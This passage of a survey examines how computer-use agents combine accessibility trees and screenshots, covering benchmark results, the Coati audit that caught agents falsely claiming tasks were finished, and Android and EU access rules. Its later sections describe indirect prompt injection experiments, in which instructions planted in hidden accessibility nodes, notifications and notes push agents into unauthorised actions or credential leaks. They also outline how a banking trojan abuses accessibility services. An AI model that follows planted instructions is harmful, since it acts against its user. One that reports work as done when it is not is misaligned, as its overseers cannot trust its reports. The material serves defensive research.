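2. OmniParser-v2 analyses the screenshot and returns a box, a type and a confidence score for each element it finds.
3. The program discards any OmniParser box that overlaps a UI Automation box by more than 10%.
4. It converts the remaining OmniParser boxes into the same format as the UI Automation controls and numbers them all together.

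The overlap measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose OmniParser finds the word "Send", 40 by 20 pixels, inside the 80 by 32 button from the earlier example. It also finds a bin icon of 24 by 24 pixels inside an email row that the tree lists as a single element, 1,000 by 60 pixels:

word in the button: (40 × 20) / (80 × 32) ≈ 31%, so the program discards it  
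icon in the row: (24 × 24) / (1,000 × 60) ≈ 1%, so the program keeps it

The rule removes the duplicate "Send" and recovers an icon that the tree missed, but it always favours the tree. If the right-hand fifth of a button is an arrow that opens a menu, and the tree lists only the whole button, the arrow's IoU with the button is 20% and the program discards the arrow. A leftover node for a control that has disappeared could also remove a correct detection in the same place.

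Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested each source alone and then the merged list, on Windows Agent Arena and on 49 Windows tasks from OSWorld:

| Source of controls | GPT-4o, Arena | GPT-4o, OSWorld | o1, Arena | o1, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI Automation | 23.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| OmniParser-v2 | 26.6% | 14.3% | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| Both | 26.6% | 22.4% | 27.9% | 28.6% |

With GPT-4o, the merged list only matched the better single source on each benchmark. The merged list is still useful because the better source was OmniParser on one benchmark and UI Automation on the other, and a developer may not know in advance which will suit an application. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, the agent completed about four more tasks on the Arena and two more on OSWorld with the merged list than with the better single source.

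These gains are small compared with the unexplained variation in the paper. In its main results, the version that reads only UI Automation scores 16.3% on the OSWorld tasks with either model, not 22.4% or 24.5%. Merging can also cause some tasks to fail. With GPT-4o on OSWorld, the agent used the merged list to complete some tasks that it had failed with UI Automation alone, but the total number completed stayed the same, so it must have failed others that it had previously completed.

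### An order of preference

Tactile, the Mac software from Liu and colleagues, also merges evidence, but it ranks accessibility nodes first, then OCR, then the image itself. Each candidate shown to the model is labeled with its source. If OCR detects "Send" inside a button from the accessibility tree, Tactile combines them into one candidate with a stronger name. A word detected inside a drawing canvas stays a separate candidate, which the agent can only click by position.

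Tactile also prioritizes semantic actions over clicks. After acting, it checks for evidence of the result, such as a closed dialog or a changed value, and records when that evidence is weak.

Liu and colleagues tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with and without Tactile on Mac tasks, with a limit of 100 steps. They separated tasks whose important controls had useful accessibility data from those where the data was missing or unreliable:

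| Tasks | Codex | Codex with Tactile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% | 8.9 points |
| Good trees | 45.2% | 55.3% | 10.0 points |
| Poor trees | 27.8% | 33.3% | 5.6 points |

The gain was larger where trees were good, as one would expect if the accessibility data was responsible. But the paper gives no uncertainty estimates, and the groups are small. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 150 tasks, of which 36 had poor trees. On those 36, Codex would have gone from 10 successes to 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

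A second test covered 96 tasks and four agents. With Tactile, the completion rate rose from 38.5% to 50.0% for Codex, from 33.3% to 43.8% for Claude Code, from 33.3% to 40.6% for OpenCode and from 41.7% to 43.8% for Goose. These gains are upper bounds, because the "with Tactile" score counts a task as completed if the agent succeeded in any of three settings: without Tactile, with Tactile available, or with explicit instructions to use it. The score therefore can't fall below the one without Tactile, and the extra attempts would probably raise it even if Tactile had no effect.

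To see how much repetition alone could add, suppose that an agent always completes 30 of the 96 tasks, completes another 14 half the time and never completes the rest. These numbers are invented, but they give the same baseline as Codex:

one attempt: 30 + 14 × 0.5 = 37 tasks, or 38.5%  
best of three: 30 + 14 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 42 tasks, or 44%

In this example, the extra attempts account for about half of Codex's apparent gain. A user would also need to know which setting to choose for each task. The comparison of Codex on about 150 tasks is better evidence because it doesn't combine the settings in this way.

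*Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar order on Android. Its agent is an app that runs an accessibility service. The agent uses the accessibility tree when it finds enough labelled, visible controls that it can operate. Otherwise, a small model turns the screenshot into a list of elements. OCR fills in text for unlabelled nodes. Coati completed 86.5% of AndroidWorld's tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged over three trials. Artemis, an open-source agent with the same model and access to the phone, completed 77.6%. The two agents differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether Coati's way of combining observations caused the gap.

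### Which channel produces the gain

Tactile changes what the agent observes, how it acts and how it checks the result, but Liu and colleagues did not test these changes separately. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them. Its system gives an agent accessibility tools and screenshot tools alongside its ability to write code and run commands. The system does not rank the tools, so the model chooses one at each step.

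The researchers removed one channel at a time and ran GPT-5.4 three times on 361 OSWorld tasks. The score is the average over tasks and includes partial credit:

| Tools | Average score | Range over three runs | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, accessibility and screenshots | 65.6% | 65.0–66.2% | 28.6 |
| Code and accessibility | 66.1% | 64.7–67.9% | 32.2 |
| Code and screenshots | 62.8% | 62.3–63.5% | 33.3 |

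Adding the accessibility tools to code and screenshots raised the score by 2.8 points, or about ten tasks, and the score ranges with and without the tools do not overlap. Adding screenshots to code and accessibility made no clear difference to the score but reduced the number of steps by about 11%.

This result does not mean that agents can normally do without screenshots, because GPT-5.4 did much of its work without the graphical interface. It ran about 15 shell commands per task and made only about 10 calls to the accessibility and screenshot tools. An agent that can only click and type would probably lose more performance without screenshots.

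The 2.8 points also combine several effects, because an agent without the accessibility tools loses the tree, semantic actions and automatic reports of what each action changed. The experiment supports including the accessibility channel as a whole but can't show which part matters most.

Models also differ in how much they use the accessibility channel. It accounted for 80% of GPT-5.4's calls to the two desktop tools, 68% of Grok 4.7's and 51% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, but only 6% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Claude still scored 71.6%, more than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. A model that works well from screenshots may gain little from an accessibility tree.

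### Semantic actions and coordinate clicks

None of these tests gives two agents the same observations and lets only one of them use semantic actions, so the evidence about the value of semantic actions is indirect.

When models can use both channels, they often use screenshots only to look at the screen and act through the accessibility channel. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok each used the screenshot tool on many OSWorld tasks, and they followed this pattern on about 30% of those tasks. This suggests that semantic actions are convenient for these models, but it doesn't prove that such actions work better. Claude's score shows that an agent can also do well using mostly coordinates.

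Particular failures give clearer evidence. Ying and colleagues found that some Android lists ignore taps from an accessibility service, apparently because the simulated touch doesn't come from a touchscreen. If a tap on a list item changes nothing, Coati requests the node's click action instead. Google recommends the opposite order. An agent that has both methods can recover when either one fails.

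How a tool handles semantic actions may matter as much as whether it offers them. Wang and colleagues compared their system with CUA Driver, an open-source tool that also lets agents act on elements from the tree. Even without screenshots, their system scored 3.8 points more than CUA Driver and needed 21% fewer steps. They attribute this to their system's ability to perform several actions in one call, wait for the expected state and report the changes. The tools also differ in other ways. For example, CUA Driver tries to work in the background so that the user can keep using the computer.

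### Checking before and after an action

An agent can use the accessibility tree to check whether a planned action is still possible. UFO2 has the model plan several actions at once, then checks through UI Automation that each target is visible and enabled before acting on it. In one example, the agent planned to click "Paste", "Quick Style" and "Grid Filled". After the second click, the third control was no longer there, so the program stopped and requested a new plan from the model. On ten OSWorld tasks that GPT-4o completed both with and without this method, the method reduced the average number of steps from 13.3 to 7.4. The overall success rate hardly changed.

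After an action, the tree can show what changed. Wang and colleagues' system compares the tree with the last version the model received and returns the differences. For a checkbox, the report might be "checked: false → true". The agent can also add a wait to a group of actions:

```
press "Save"
wait until the "Save as" dialog closes
press "Close"
```

If the dialog stays open because the file already exists, the wait times out and the system never presses "Close". The model then gets a report of where the sequence stopped. An agent that sent all its clicks without checking could have clicked on the new dialog by mistake.

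Checking single actions doesn't establish that the whole task is complete. Coati therefore also audits the agent's claim to have finished. A small model compares the task with the current screen, the last screen from each other app the agent used and a record of any repeated actions. Ying and colleagues ran AndroidWorld with and without Coati's checks:

| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
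| Trials | 1 | 3 |
| Success rate | 89.7% | 86.5% on average |
| Claims of completion | 112 | 299 |
| False claims | 9 (8.0%) | 16 (5.4%) |

The share of false claims fell by about a third, although nine false claims in one trial is a small basis for comparison. The success rate did not rise, as the first trial with checks also reached 89.7% and the later two were lower. The main benefit for users would be more accurate reports, because an agent that reports failing to send an email is less harmful than one that wrongly says it sent it.

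The audit rejected 61 claims over the three trials, and the agent went on to complete 40 of those tasks. That figure may overstate the improvement, because some of the rejected claims may have been correct already. Ying and colleagues describe such a case from another test, in which the agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold". It hid all six, but the audit rejected its claim three times because no single screen showed them all. In a different run the agent hid only one of the six, and the audit accepted the claim because the other five were further down the list. Coati now records which items it has handled and whether it reached the end of the list, information that neither an accessibility tree nor a screenshot of the final screen would have contained.

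### The costs of combining

Using both channels can mean sending the model more data. Takeshita and colleagues note that agents which combine text and images often need more computation. But the cost depends on how the system combines them. By default, CUA Driver returns a tree and a screenshot together, and it used about 2.18 million input tokens per OSWorld task. Wang and colleagues' system sends a shortened tree and takes a screenshot only when needed, and it used 0.94 million. Part of the difference comes from taking fewer steps, but the system also used fewer tokens per step:

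CUA Driver: 2,181,000 / 40.74 ≈ 53,500  
Hybrid Computer Use: 941,000 / 28.60 ≈ 32,900

The combined system even used about 10% fewer tokens than the version without accessibility tools, because it needed fewer steps.

Both channels also take time. Bonatti and colleagues report that querying the UI Automation tree took from a few seconds to several minutes, depending on the screen. In a recorded Zoom task on the Mac, Tactile read trees of up to 468 elements in less than a second. Visual detection added about one second to each UFO2 step, with the vision model running on a separate machine with a powerful graphics processor.

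The two channels can also contradict each other. In a GIMP task, GPT-5.4 typed "Square" into a field through the accessibility channel, but the updated tree did not include the new value. A screenshot showed the text, and the agent continued. Without the screenshot, it might have typed the word again. Coati's progress display, which lies on top of other apps, caused another mismatch. While the display could receive touches, Android marked almost everything beneath it as invisible, and Coati's tree kept only 2 of 63 nodes, although a screenshot would still have shown the app underneath.

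Sometimes the conflict comes from the prompt. When Ying and colleagues gave the model some positions in pixels and others on a standard scale, it copied pixel values where it should have used the scale.

Evidence from one channel can also become outdated when the agent acts through the other. Pressing a button through the tree might open a dialog over the place the agent had chosen to click from an earlier screenshot. Before clicking, Wang and colleagues' system compares the current arrangement of windows with that screenshot, and if the arrangement has changed, it blocks the click and returns a new image. Before a semantic action, it checks that the original element still exists, and it won't substitute another with a similar name. About 0.8% of GPT-5.4's calls to the desktop tools ended in an error because the evidence was outdated.

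More tools also give the model more ways to make mistakes. Without written guidance on how to use the accessibility and screenshot tools, 17.4% of GPT-5.4's calls to them were malformed. With guidance, only 1.4% were, and the average score rose from 64.0% to 65.6%. That 1.6-point gain is more than half as large as the gain from adding the accessibility channel, so poor documentation could cancel much of the benefit of combining the two channels.

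Finally, developers have to write and maintain separate code for each operating system. Wang and colleagues wrote separate components in Python for Linux, Swift for the Mac and C# for Windows. Tactile works best on the Mac and has only early support for Windows. A screenshot-only agent also needs some code for each system to capture the screen and send input, but it doesn't have to translate each system's roles, states and actions into a common form.

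*MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) proposes a shared format to reduce this duplication. It would use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools. Tactile and the system by Wang and colleagues already use MCP. Someone would still have to write code to convert each platform's tree into the shared format. The proposal does not include a working test.

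## Attack experiments on agents that read trees

An agent's prompt combines the user's request with text from the screen, some of which other people may have written. An *indirect prompt injection* attack places instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a product review, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to applications that put a developer's instructions and outside data into one natural-language context, with no reliable way to separate them.

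Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's calendar, and a stranger has sent an invitation with an instruction in its description. The agent should treat that instruction as part of the event. If it mistakes the instruction for part of its task, it may open another app and pass on information it finds there.

According to *LoginTrap* (2026), attackers can attack a web agent through a page's text and structure, including its accessibility tree, or through visual elements such as pop-ups and banners. Trees carry a particular risk because a node can hold text that never appears on the screen. This text is often legitimate, such as an icon's content description, but a sighted person watching the agent would not see a malicious instruction in the same field. Unlike malware that abuses accessibility services, this attack doesn't require accessibility permission, because the agent reads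 the planted text itself.

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, tested a browser agent that reads each page as an accessibility tree and runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The researchers used a search program to find text that would make this model take a chosen action whatever the user had asked for. On each of five websites, they tried the text with 200 different requests, and it worked at least 83% of the time. On 11 login pages that the search had not used, the agent leaked both the username and the password on three pages and one of the two on three more. Text that worked on this model failed on two others, so an attacker would have to know which model an agent uses.

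### Nine places for an instruction

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) used instructions in ordinary language to attack two Android agents that rely mainly on the accessibility tree. MobileRun, whose numbered lists appeared in the Android example, can act directly or add a planning step. Mobile-Use divides the work among several components, such as a planner and an executor. Each agent ran on Samsung phones with two open models, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B.

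The researchers planted instructions in nine places, one at a time. In eight of them, the instruction was to leave the task, open Settings, find the phone's build number and include it in the answer, which is harmless but not something the user requested. The ninth place was an AppCard, a guide that MobileRun gives its planner for operating a particular app. AppCards reach the model without passing through the tree, and the instruction planted there was to take a different unauthorised action.

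MobileRun ran with and without planning, and with and without screenshots, which makes four configurations. Only the two with planning use AppCards. Mobile-Use ran in one configuration, which includes screenshots. With five trials per setting, the total was 420:

MobileRun: (8 places × 4 configurations + 1 place × 2 configurations) × 2 models × 5 = 340  
Mobile-Use: 8 places × 1 configuration × 2 models × 5 = 80

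Deivasigamani and colleagues read the logs and recorded three outcomes for each trial. They counted *influence* if the instruction became part of the model's reasoning or plan, but not if the model only quoted it in a summary. An *unauthorised action* meant taking at least one step towards the attacker's goal, such as opening Settings. A *completed attack* also had to reveal the result the attacker wanted.

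| | Influence | Unauthorised action | Completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 0.922 | 0.889 | 0.822 |
| MobileRun, Qwen | 0.578 | 0.561 | 0.544 |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.150 |

These rates weight each place equally. MobileRun's rates include the AppCard attack, which succeeded in all 20 trials and has no counterpart in Mobile-Use. Excluding that attack and all runs without screenshots, MobileRun's rates of completed attacks are 0.74 with Gemma and 0.44 with Qwen. On this fairer comparison, the two agents were about equally vulnerable with Gemma, and Mobile-Use was safer with Qwen.

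The separate measures show failures that a count of completed attacks would miss. Mobile-Use with Qwen never completed the attack when it read the calendar, but the instruction influenced it in three of five trials, and in two of those it took at least one unauthorised step.

### Hidden nodes and visible text

Rates of completed attacks varied widely between places:

| Place of the instruction | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
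|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overlay in the browser, during a browser task | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Browser overlay, during a task in another app | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hidden node | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Web page | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Calendar event | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Note | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Contact | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 |
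| AppCard | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |

To test the hidden node, the researchers built an app that showed harmless text on screen and exposed the instruction only in its accessibility tree. MobileRun completed this attack in 95% of trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. Mobile-Use completed it in four of five trials with Gemma. With Qwen, it took unauthorised steps in four of five trials and completed the attack in two.

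Visible text on a web page worked about as well as the hidden node, so hiding the text does not seem to have made the attack more effective. Hidden text is more dangerous because the user has no chance to notice it.

The paper's sample instructions are the same for the notification, the overlays and the hidden node, but MobileRun with Qwen followed the one in the hidden node far more often. One possible reason is that the user had asked for a summary of the app's contents, which included the hidden instruction, whereas the overlays interrupted unrelated work.

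### Adding screenshots

MobileRun's configurations show what happens when a model that reads the tree also receives a screenshot:

| Completed attacks on MobileRun | Tree | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, acting directly | 0.85 (34 of 40) | 0.90 (36 of 40) |
| Gemma, with planning | 0.89 (40 of 45) | 0.62 (28 of 45) |
| Qwen, acting directly | 0.55 (22 of 40) | 0.43 (17 of 40) |
| Qwen, with planning | 0.58 (26 of 45) | 0.51 (23 of 45) |

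The success rate fell in three settings and rose slightly in the fourth. The only large change was for Gemma with planning, which completed 12 fewer attacks. Nine of those 12 involved notifications and overlays, which a person could also have seen.

Across both models and both ways of acting, the hidden-node attack succeeded against MobileRun in 16 of 20 trials without screenshots and 16 of 20 with them. The models could have seen from the screenshots that the instruction was not on the screen, but they apparently made little use of this evidence.

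With five trials per setting, a single trial changes the rate by 20 percentage points. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a much lower true rate. An attack that works 55% of the time would produce that result about once in twenty sets of trials:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

The phones may also have kept traces of earlier trials, such as an open Settings page, which would make later attacks easier to complete. More importantly, no agent worked from screenshots alone, so the study can show that reading a tree is risky but not whether it is riskier than reading a screenshot.

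### Attacks aimed at each channel

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, attacked both channels. They tried 11 kinds of attack on nine mobile agents, four of them commercial products that they did not name. In one attack, an extra window disturbed the accessibility tree. In another, misleading text appeared on the screen while the tree stayed undisturbed. The table gives successes out of ten for the agents whose results differ most clearly:

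| Agent | Main source of information | Disturbed tree | Misleading text on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent | Screenshot | 0 | 9 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | Screenshot | 0 | 10 |
| AutoDroid | Tree | 10 | 3 |
| DroidBot-GPT | Tree | 10 | 2 |
| Agent-D, visual mode | Screenshot | 2 | 8 |
| Agent-D, structural mode | Tree | 9 | 0 |

Agent-D gives the closest comparison because it is one product with two ways of reading the screen. Each mode was vulnerable mainly to the attack on its own channel. The two columns measure different kinds of harm, since a disturbed tree usually made the agent stop or repeat itself, while misleading text could make it do something the user had not requested.

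Some attacks exploited the way an agent acts. One used an invisible window to intercept taps and succeeded ten times out of ten in both of Agent-D's modes. Reading the screen through a different channel did not protect the agent because it still tapped at a screen position.

### The same text in both channels

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking JARVIS*, came closer to a ranking by placing the same misleading text in the tree and the screenshot. They used 210 screenshots from 14 commercial apps to create 840 single-step tasks. The misleading text was always in places that outsiders can normally edit, such as posts and product descriptions. These are the shares of attacks that misled each model:

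| | Tree | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

The attacks misled all three models least often when they had the tree alone and most often when they had both the tree and an image. The researchers suggest that models accept content in an image more readily than text, and that matching text in the tree then seems to confirm it.

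The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each kind of observation was tested with a different agent. Being misled more often didn't always mean worse results overall. Under attack, Claude chose the correct action in 64.1% of tasks with both channels and 63.1% with the tree alone, because its accuracy before the attack was higher with both. The test also doesn't measure the risk of hidden nodes, since the tree and the image always agreed.

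*It's a TRAP!* (December 2025) tested six models on copies of popular websites and, in its main experiments, gave them only the accessibility tree. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link, which happened in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%). Success rates ranged from 13% against GPT-5 to 43% against DeepSeek-R1. Buttons produced about three and a half times as many successes as links.

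In a smaller experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site, the attack succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and 11 of 105 (10.5%) with the tree and a screenshot. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the data are roughly compatible with the screenshot changing the success rate by anything from −6 to +10 percentage points. They rule out a large effect on that site with that model, but not a modest one. This experiment also has no reported result for screenshots alone.

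An agent that uses only screenshots may also read text that its user cannot see. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, covered a phone's screen with text so faint that people would normally miss it. Six vision models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials at every strength tested. Screenshots also include the corners that a phone's rounded display cuts off, and all five agents tested could read text there. These experiments measured whether models could read the text, not how often they would obey it.

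### Defences inside the agent

Deivasigamani and colleagues propose several defences but do not test them. The first is for the agent to track where each piece of text came from by recording the source app, the element and whether the user can see the text. The agent would keep this record as the text passes between components. Text from a notification or a contact could then appear in a summary but could not change the plan unless the user had allowed it. That exception matters for requests such as "follow the steps in this email".

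They also suggest comparing the tree with the screenshot to find text that only the agent can read. This could catch the hidden node, but not the visible instructions in notes or web pages. An agent also couldn't discard every mismatch, because the tree contains useful content that the screenshot lacks, such as icon descriptions and text further down a document.

A third proposal is to check actions that move from one app to another. If the user asked for a summary of a note, opening Settings would require a policy check or the user's confirmation. Such a check should catch the build-number attacks, but it would miss an instruction to delete another note in the same app.

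Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend basing the rule that triggers a confirmation on the action itself. They point out that if the model decides which actions are sensitive, an attacker who controls what it sees can make a dangerous action look routine.

Wu and colleagues tested a defence that compares several sources. They changed Mobile-Agent-v2 to match each action against the tree and the screen, compare on-screen text more strictly with the user's request, and check the screen again before acting. With these changes, misleading text succeeded in two of ten trials, down from all ten, and invisible windows and pop-ups no longer worked. Disturbing the tree still had no effect, even though the agent now used the tree for checking. The researchers introduced all the changes together. They did not report how the changes affected ordinary tasks, so the protected agent may refuse or fail more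 legitimate requests.

Training and filtering gave weaker protection in the tests by Liu, Li and colleagues. They trained a small vision model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on examples that included attacks. Its accuracy under attack rose from 23.0% to 30.0%, but attacks also misled it more often, in 33.0% of cases compared with 27.9% before training. A detector based on GPT-4o mini flagged 37.9% of screens with misleading text and 10.3% of harmless ones. Looking for visual flaws may not help much, because *MIRAGE* (2026) found that how realistic an attack looked did not predict whether it would succeed.

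*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four defences on desktop computers, in addition to those built into the agents, and found none adequate. In full tasks, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% of the time against one based on Claude Opus 4.6, which had stronger built-in defences. In other tests, agents often tried to carry out the attacker's goal but failed because they lacked the skill. More capable agents could therefore complete more of these attacks unless their defences also improve.

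## Released agents and the rules on who may read the tree

An agent's permissions limit the harm it can do if it follows a planted instruction, and platforms control which apps it can read and operate. In 2026, Google and Apple began to restrict accessibility access more strictly to assistive technology. The European Union ordered Google to give rival AI assistants other ways to read and operate Android, and the messaging app Signal started to block assistants from capturing its screen. How much these measures affect an agent depends on the channel it uses.

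### What released agents read

Anthropic released its first computer-use tool, which lets developers connect a model to a computer, in October 2024, and OpenAI's first such tool reached developers in March 2025. Both were built around screenshots, and the model has to work out where to click from the image.

These tools don't need an accessibility tree, but developers can add one, as the tests of combined systems did with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude.

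Browser agents make more use of page structure. A browser can supply the accessibility tree of its own pages, so an agent inside it doesn't need the operating system's permission to read other applications. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, it told website owners that Atlas uses ARIA roles and labels to interpret their pages. Microsoft's Playwright MCP, a free tool that connects language models to a browser, sends the model a text version of the accessibility tree by default. Anthropic's Chrome extension can read a page's elements as a tree and take screenshots.

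Microsoft's research agents rely heavily on UI Automation. But in October 2025 the company announced Copilot Actions, an agent for ordinary Windows users, which it described as using vision to click, type and scroll in applications.

On Android, Google's assistant Gemini has access that other assistants lack. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a page of questions and answers about the EU's order to Google, describes two of the features involved. *App Functions* lets an app declare tasks that an assistant may request, such as sending a message or creating a note, so the assistant doesn't need a tree or a screenshot to do them. *Computer Control* opens apps in a separate virtual window and imitates a user there while the owner does something else on the phone. The Commission says Computer Control looks at an app's contents, which could mean an image, a tree or both.

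Muse, an AI agent from Meta, runs on the Mac and other systems. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, cites it as an example of third-party agents that ask users for deep permissions during setup, and writes that many of these agents use accessibility settings. Whittaker heads Signal and criticizes such agents, so this is weaker evidence than Meta's own documentation would be. If the user grants Muse access to the whole disk, it can also read some data directly from files, without using the accessibility tree or the screen.

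### How malware uses the same service

Android's accessibility service can read other apps and press their buttons. According to The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026), banking trojans and spyware abuse the service to steal data and act on the phone without *root access*, which is full control of the operating system. A *banking trojan* is malware that poses as a harmless app and steals from bank accounts.

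A theft might go like this, with an invented delivery app as the disguise:

1. The victim installs the app, which gives a false reason for needing accessibility access and asks the victim to turn it on.
2. When the victim opens their banking app, Android sends the malware an event.
3. The malware draws a fake login screen over the banking app and records the password.
4. It later opens the transfer page, finds the fields in the accessibility tree and fills in the thief's account number.
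5. It sends a click action to the "Transfer" button.

The malware can use the same method in the phone's settings to grant itself more permissions, and Google warns that it can also stop the victim from uninstalling it.

An agent that pays a bill for its user might make the same calls as the malware in steps 4 and 5. A click action doesn't indicate whether the phone's owner wanted the payment. Google has therefore based its restrictions on where an app came from, its category, what the user is doing when they grant access, and which data an app's developer has marked as sensitive.

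### Google's restrictions on Android

Since Android 13, released in 2022, Android has blocked accessibility access for many *sideloaded* apps, meaning apps installed from outside an app store. Users can still lift the block for a particular app in the phone's settings. Android later added protection during phone calls, when a fraudster might be giving the victim instructions. According to The Hacker News, users on a call cannot sideload apps, turn off Google's malware scanner or grant accessibility permission.

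These two measures make it harder to turn a service on, while the *accessibilityDataSensitive* flag limits what a running service can read and act on. Developers set the flag on individual elements, such as a bank balance or the "Transfer" button. TalkBack can still read and press these elements because its configuration declares it to be an accessibility tool. A service without that declaration doesn't receive them and can't act on them.

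The flag complements the secure windows described earlier, which block screenshots but can leave the same information in the tree. A bank that wants to keep a balance from an agent needs both. If it marks only the balance as sensitive, the agent's tree would still contain the heading "Current account" with nothing below it, and the agent might report that the account page had failed to load.

Google also restricts agents through the rules of its app store, Google Play. The rules prohibit apps from using the accessibility service to autonomously initiate, plan and carry out actions or decisions, which is essentially what a GUI agent does. Screen readers and programs for switch, voice or braille input can qualify to declare themselves accessibility tools, but assistants and automation tools can't. They may still use the service for some purposes if they explain this to the user and get consent.

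Android 17 adds a stricter rule for people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional mode that activates Android's strongest security features together. Google announced on 1 October 2026 that in this mode only verified apps in the accessibility-tool category can use the service. Users can no longer exempt an agent by turning it on in the settings.

The restrictions affect agents differently depending on how people get them:

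| How the agent reaches the phone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| App from Google Play | Store rules against autonomous action |
| Sideloaded app | Extra step in the settings before the user can turn on the service |
| Either, on a phone with Advanced Protection | No accessibility access unless Google has verified the app as an accessibility tool |
| Gemini's Computer Control | None of these, because it is a separate system feature |

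The EU's case is based on the last row. Google has sound security reasons to keep general-purpose agents out of the accessibility service. But if the service is closed to them and Computer Control is available only to Google, rival assistants have no comparable way to operate apps for their users.

### What the EU ordered Google to open

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that gives the largest technology platforms extra duties towards their competitors, including letting other companies use the same operating-system features as the platforms' own services. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision specifying how this duty applies to AI assistants on Android. According to *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the measures are legally binding, but proceedings of this kind do not lead to fines.

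The decision covers 11 features. Six of them concern what an assistant can read or do on the phone:

| Feature | What a rival assistant gets | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient data | Live input from the screen, microphone and camera | No |
| Context-aware intelligence | Screen contents and other data for suggestions that the user didn't request | Yes |
| Centralised app data | Data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
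| Structured integration | Tasks that apps offer to assistants, as with App Functions | Yes |
| Screen automation | Simulated taps and typing in other apps, as with Computer Control | Yes |
| System integration | Settings such as brightness and Bluetooth | Yes |

The other five features cover ways to call up an assistant, the use of AI models on the phone, and work in the background. All 11 require the user's consent.

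Under these rules, an assistant could watch the screen without certification but would need certification to tap a button. A weakness of this arrangement, according to Bologa (2026) in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, is that users may understand why an assistant wants to see their screen but have no good way to judge whether its maker can keep what it sees secure. Bologa also reports that the Commission refused Google's request to restrict the uncertified features, reasoning that rivals need only the access that Google's own services have, but left Google a way to ask again.

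The decision requires Google to give rivals features as effective as its own, but it leaves the technical design to Google and does not open the accessibility service itself. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that an earlier draft required specific programming interfaces in several places where the final version describes only the result. Outsiders can test a documented interface more easily than a described result. Rivals could argue that an image alone is not equally effective if Computer Control gives Gemini a tree of an app's controls, but they would have little basis for demanding a tree if Gemini gets only an image.

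### The terms of access

Google has to publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027, so that other companies and the Commission can comment. The rest of the timetable is short:

- **1 May 2027:** Google publishes the final terms and starts to accept applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks.
- **1 August 2027:** The features have to be available by this date, as part of Android 18.
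- **1 August 2028:** Android has to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

Google can set conditions about privacy, security and the integrity of the system, but not commercial ones. Independent organisations will be able to certify assistants as well. Access has to be free, and Google can't limit it to the assistant the user has chosen as the phone's default. Bologa adds that Google's own services have to meet the same conditions.

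Google opposed the decision from the start. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on the day of adoption that Google argued outside apps with deep system permissions would bypass safeguards that phone manufacturers normally check. Google also claimed that the Commission had disregarded extensive evidence of harm to users. The Commission says the measures include strong safeguards for privacy and security.

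Users can choose to let an uncertified assistant use the restricted features on their own phone, and one of Google's objections is that scammers could exploit this option. The concern is plausible because banking trojans already depend on persuading people to turn on a setting. The size of the risk will depend on details such as how many steps the option takes and whether Android blocks it during phone calls.

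Bologa also writes that Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, but the linked Euronews report is about an order to share search data, which the Commission issued on the same day. The report doesn't confirm that the appeal also covers the Android decision.

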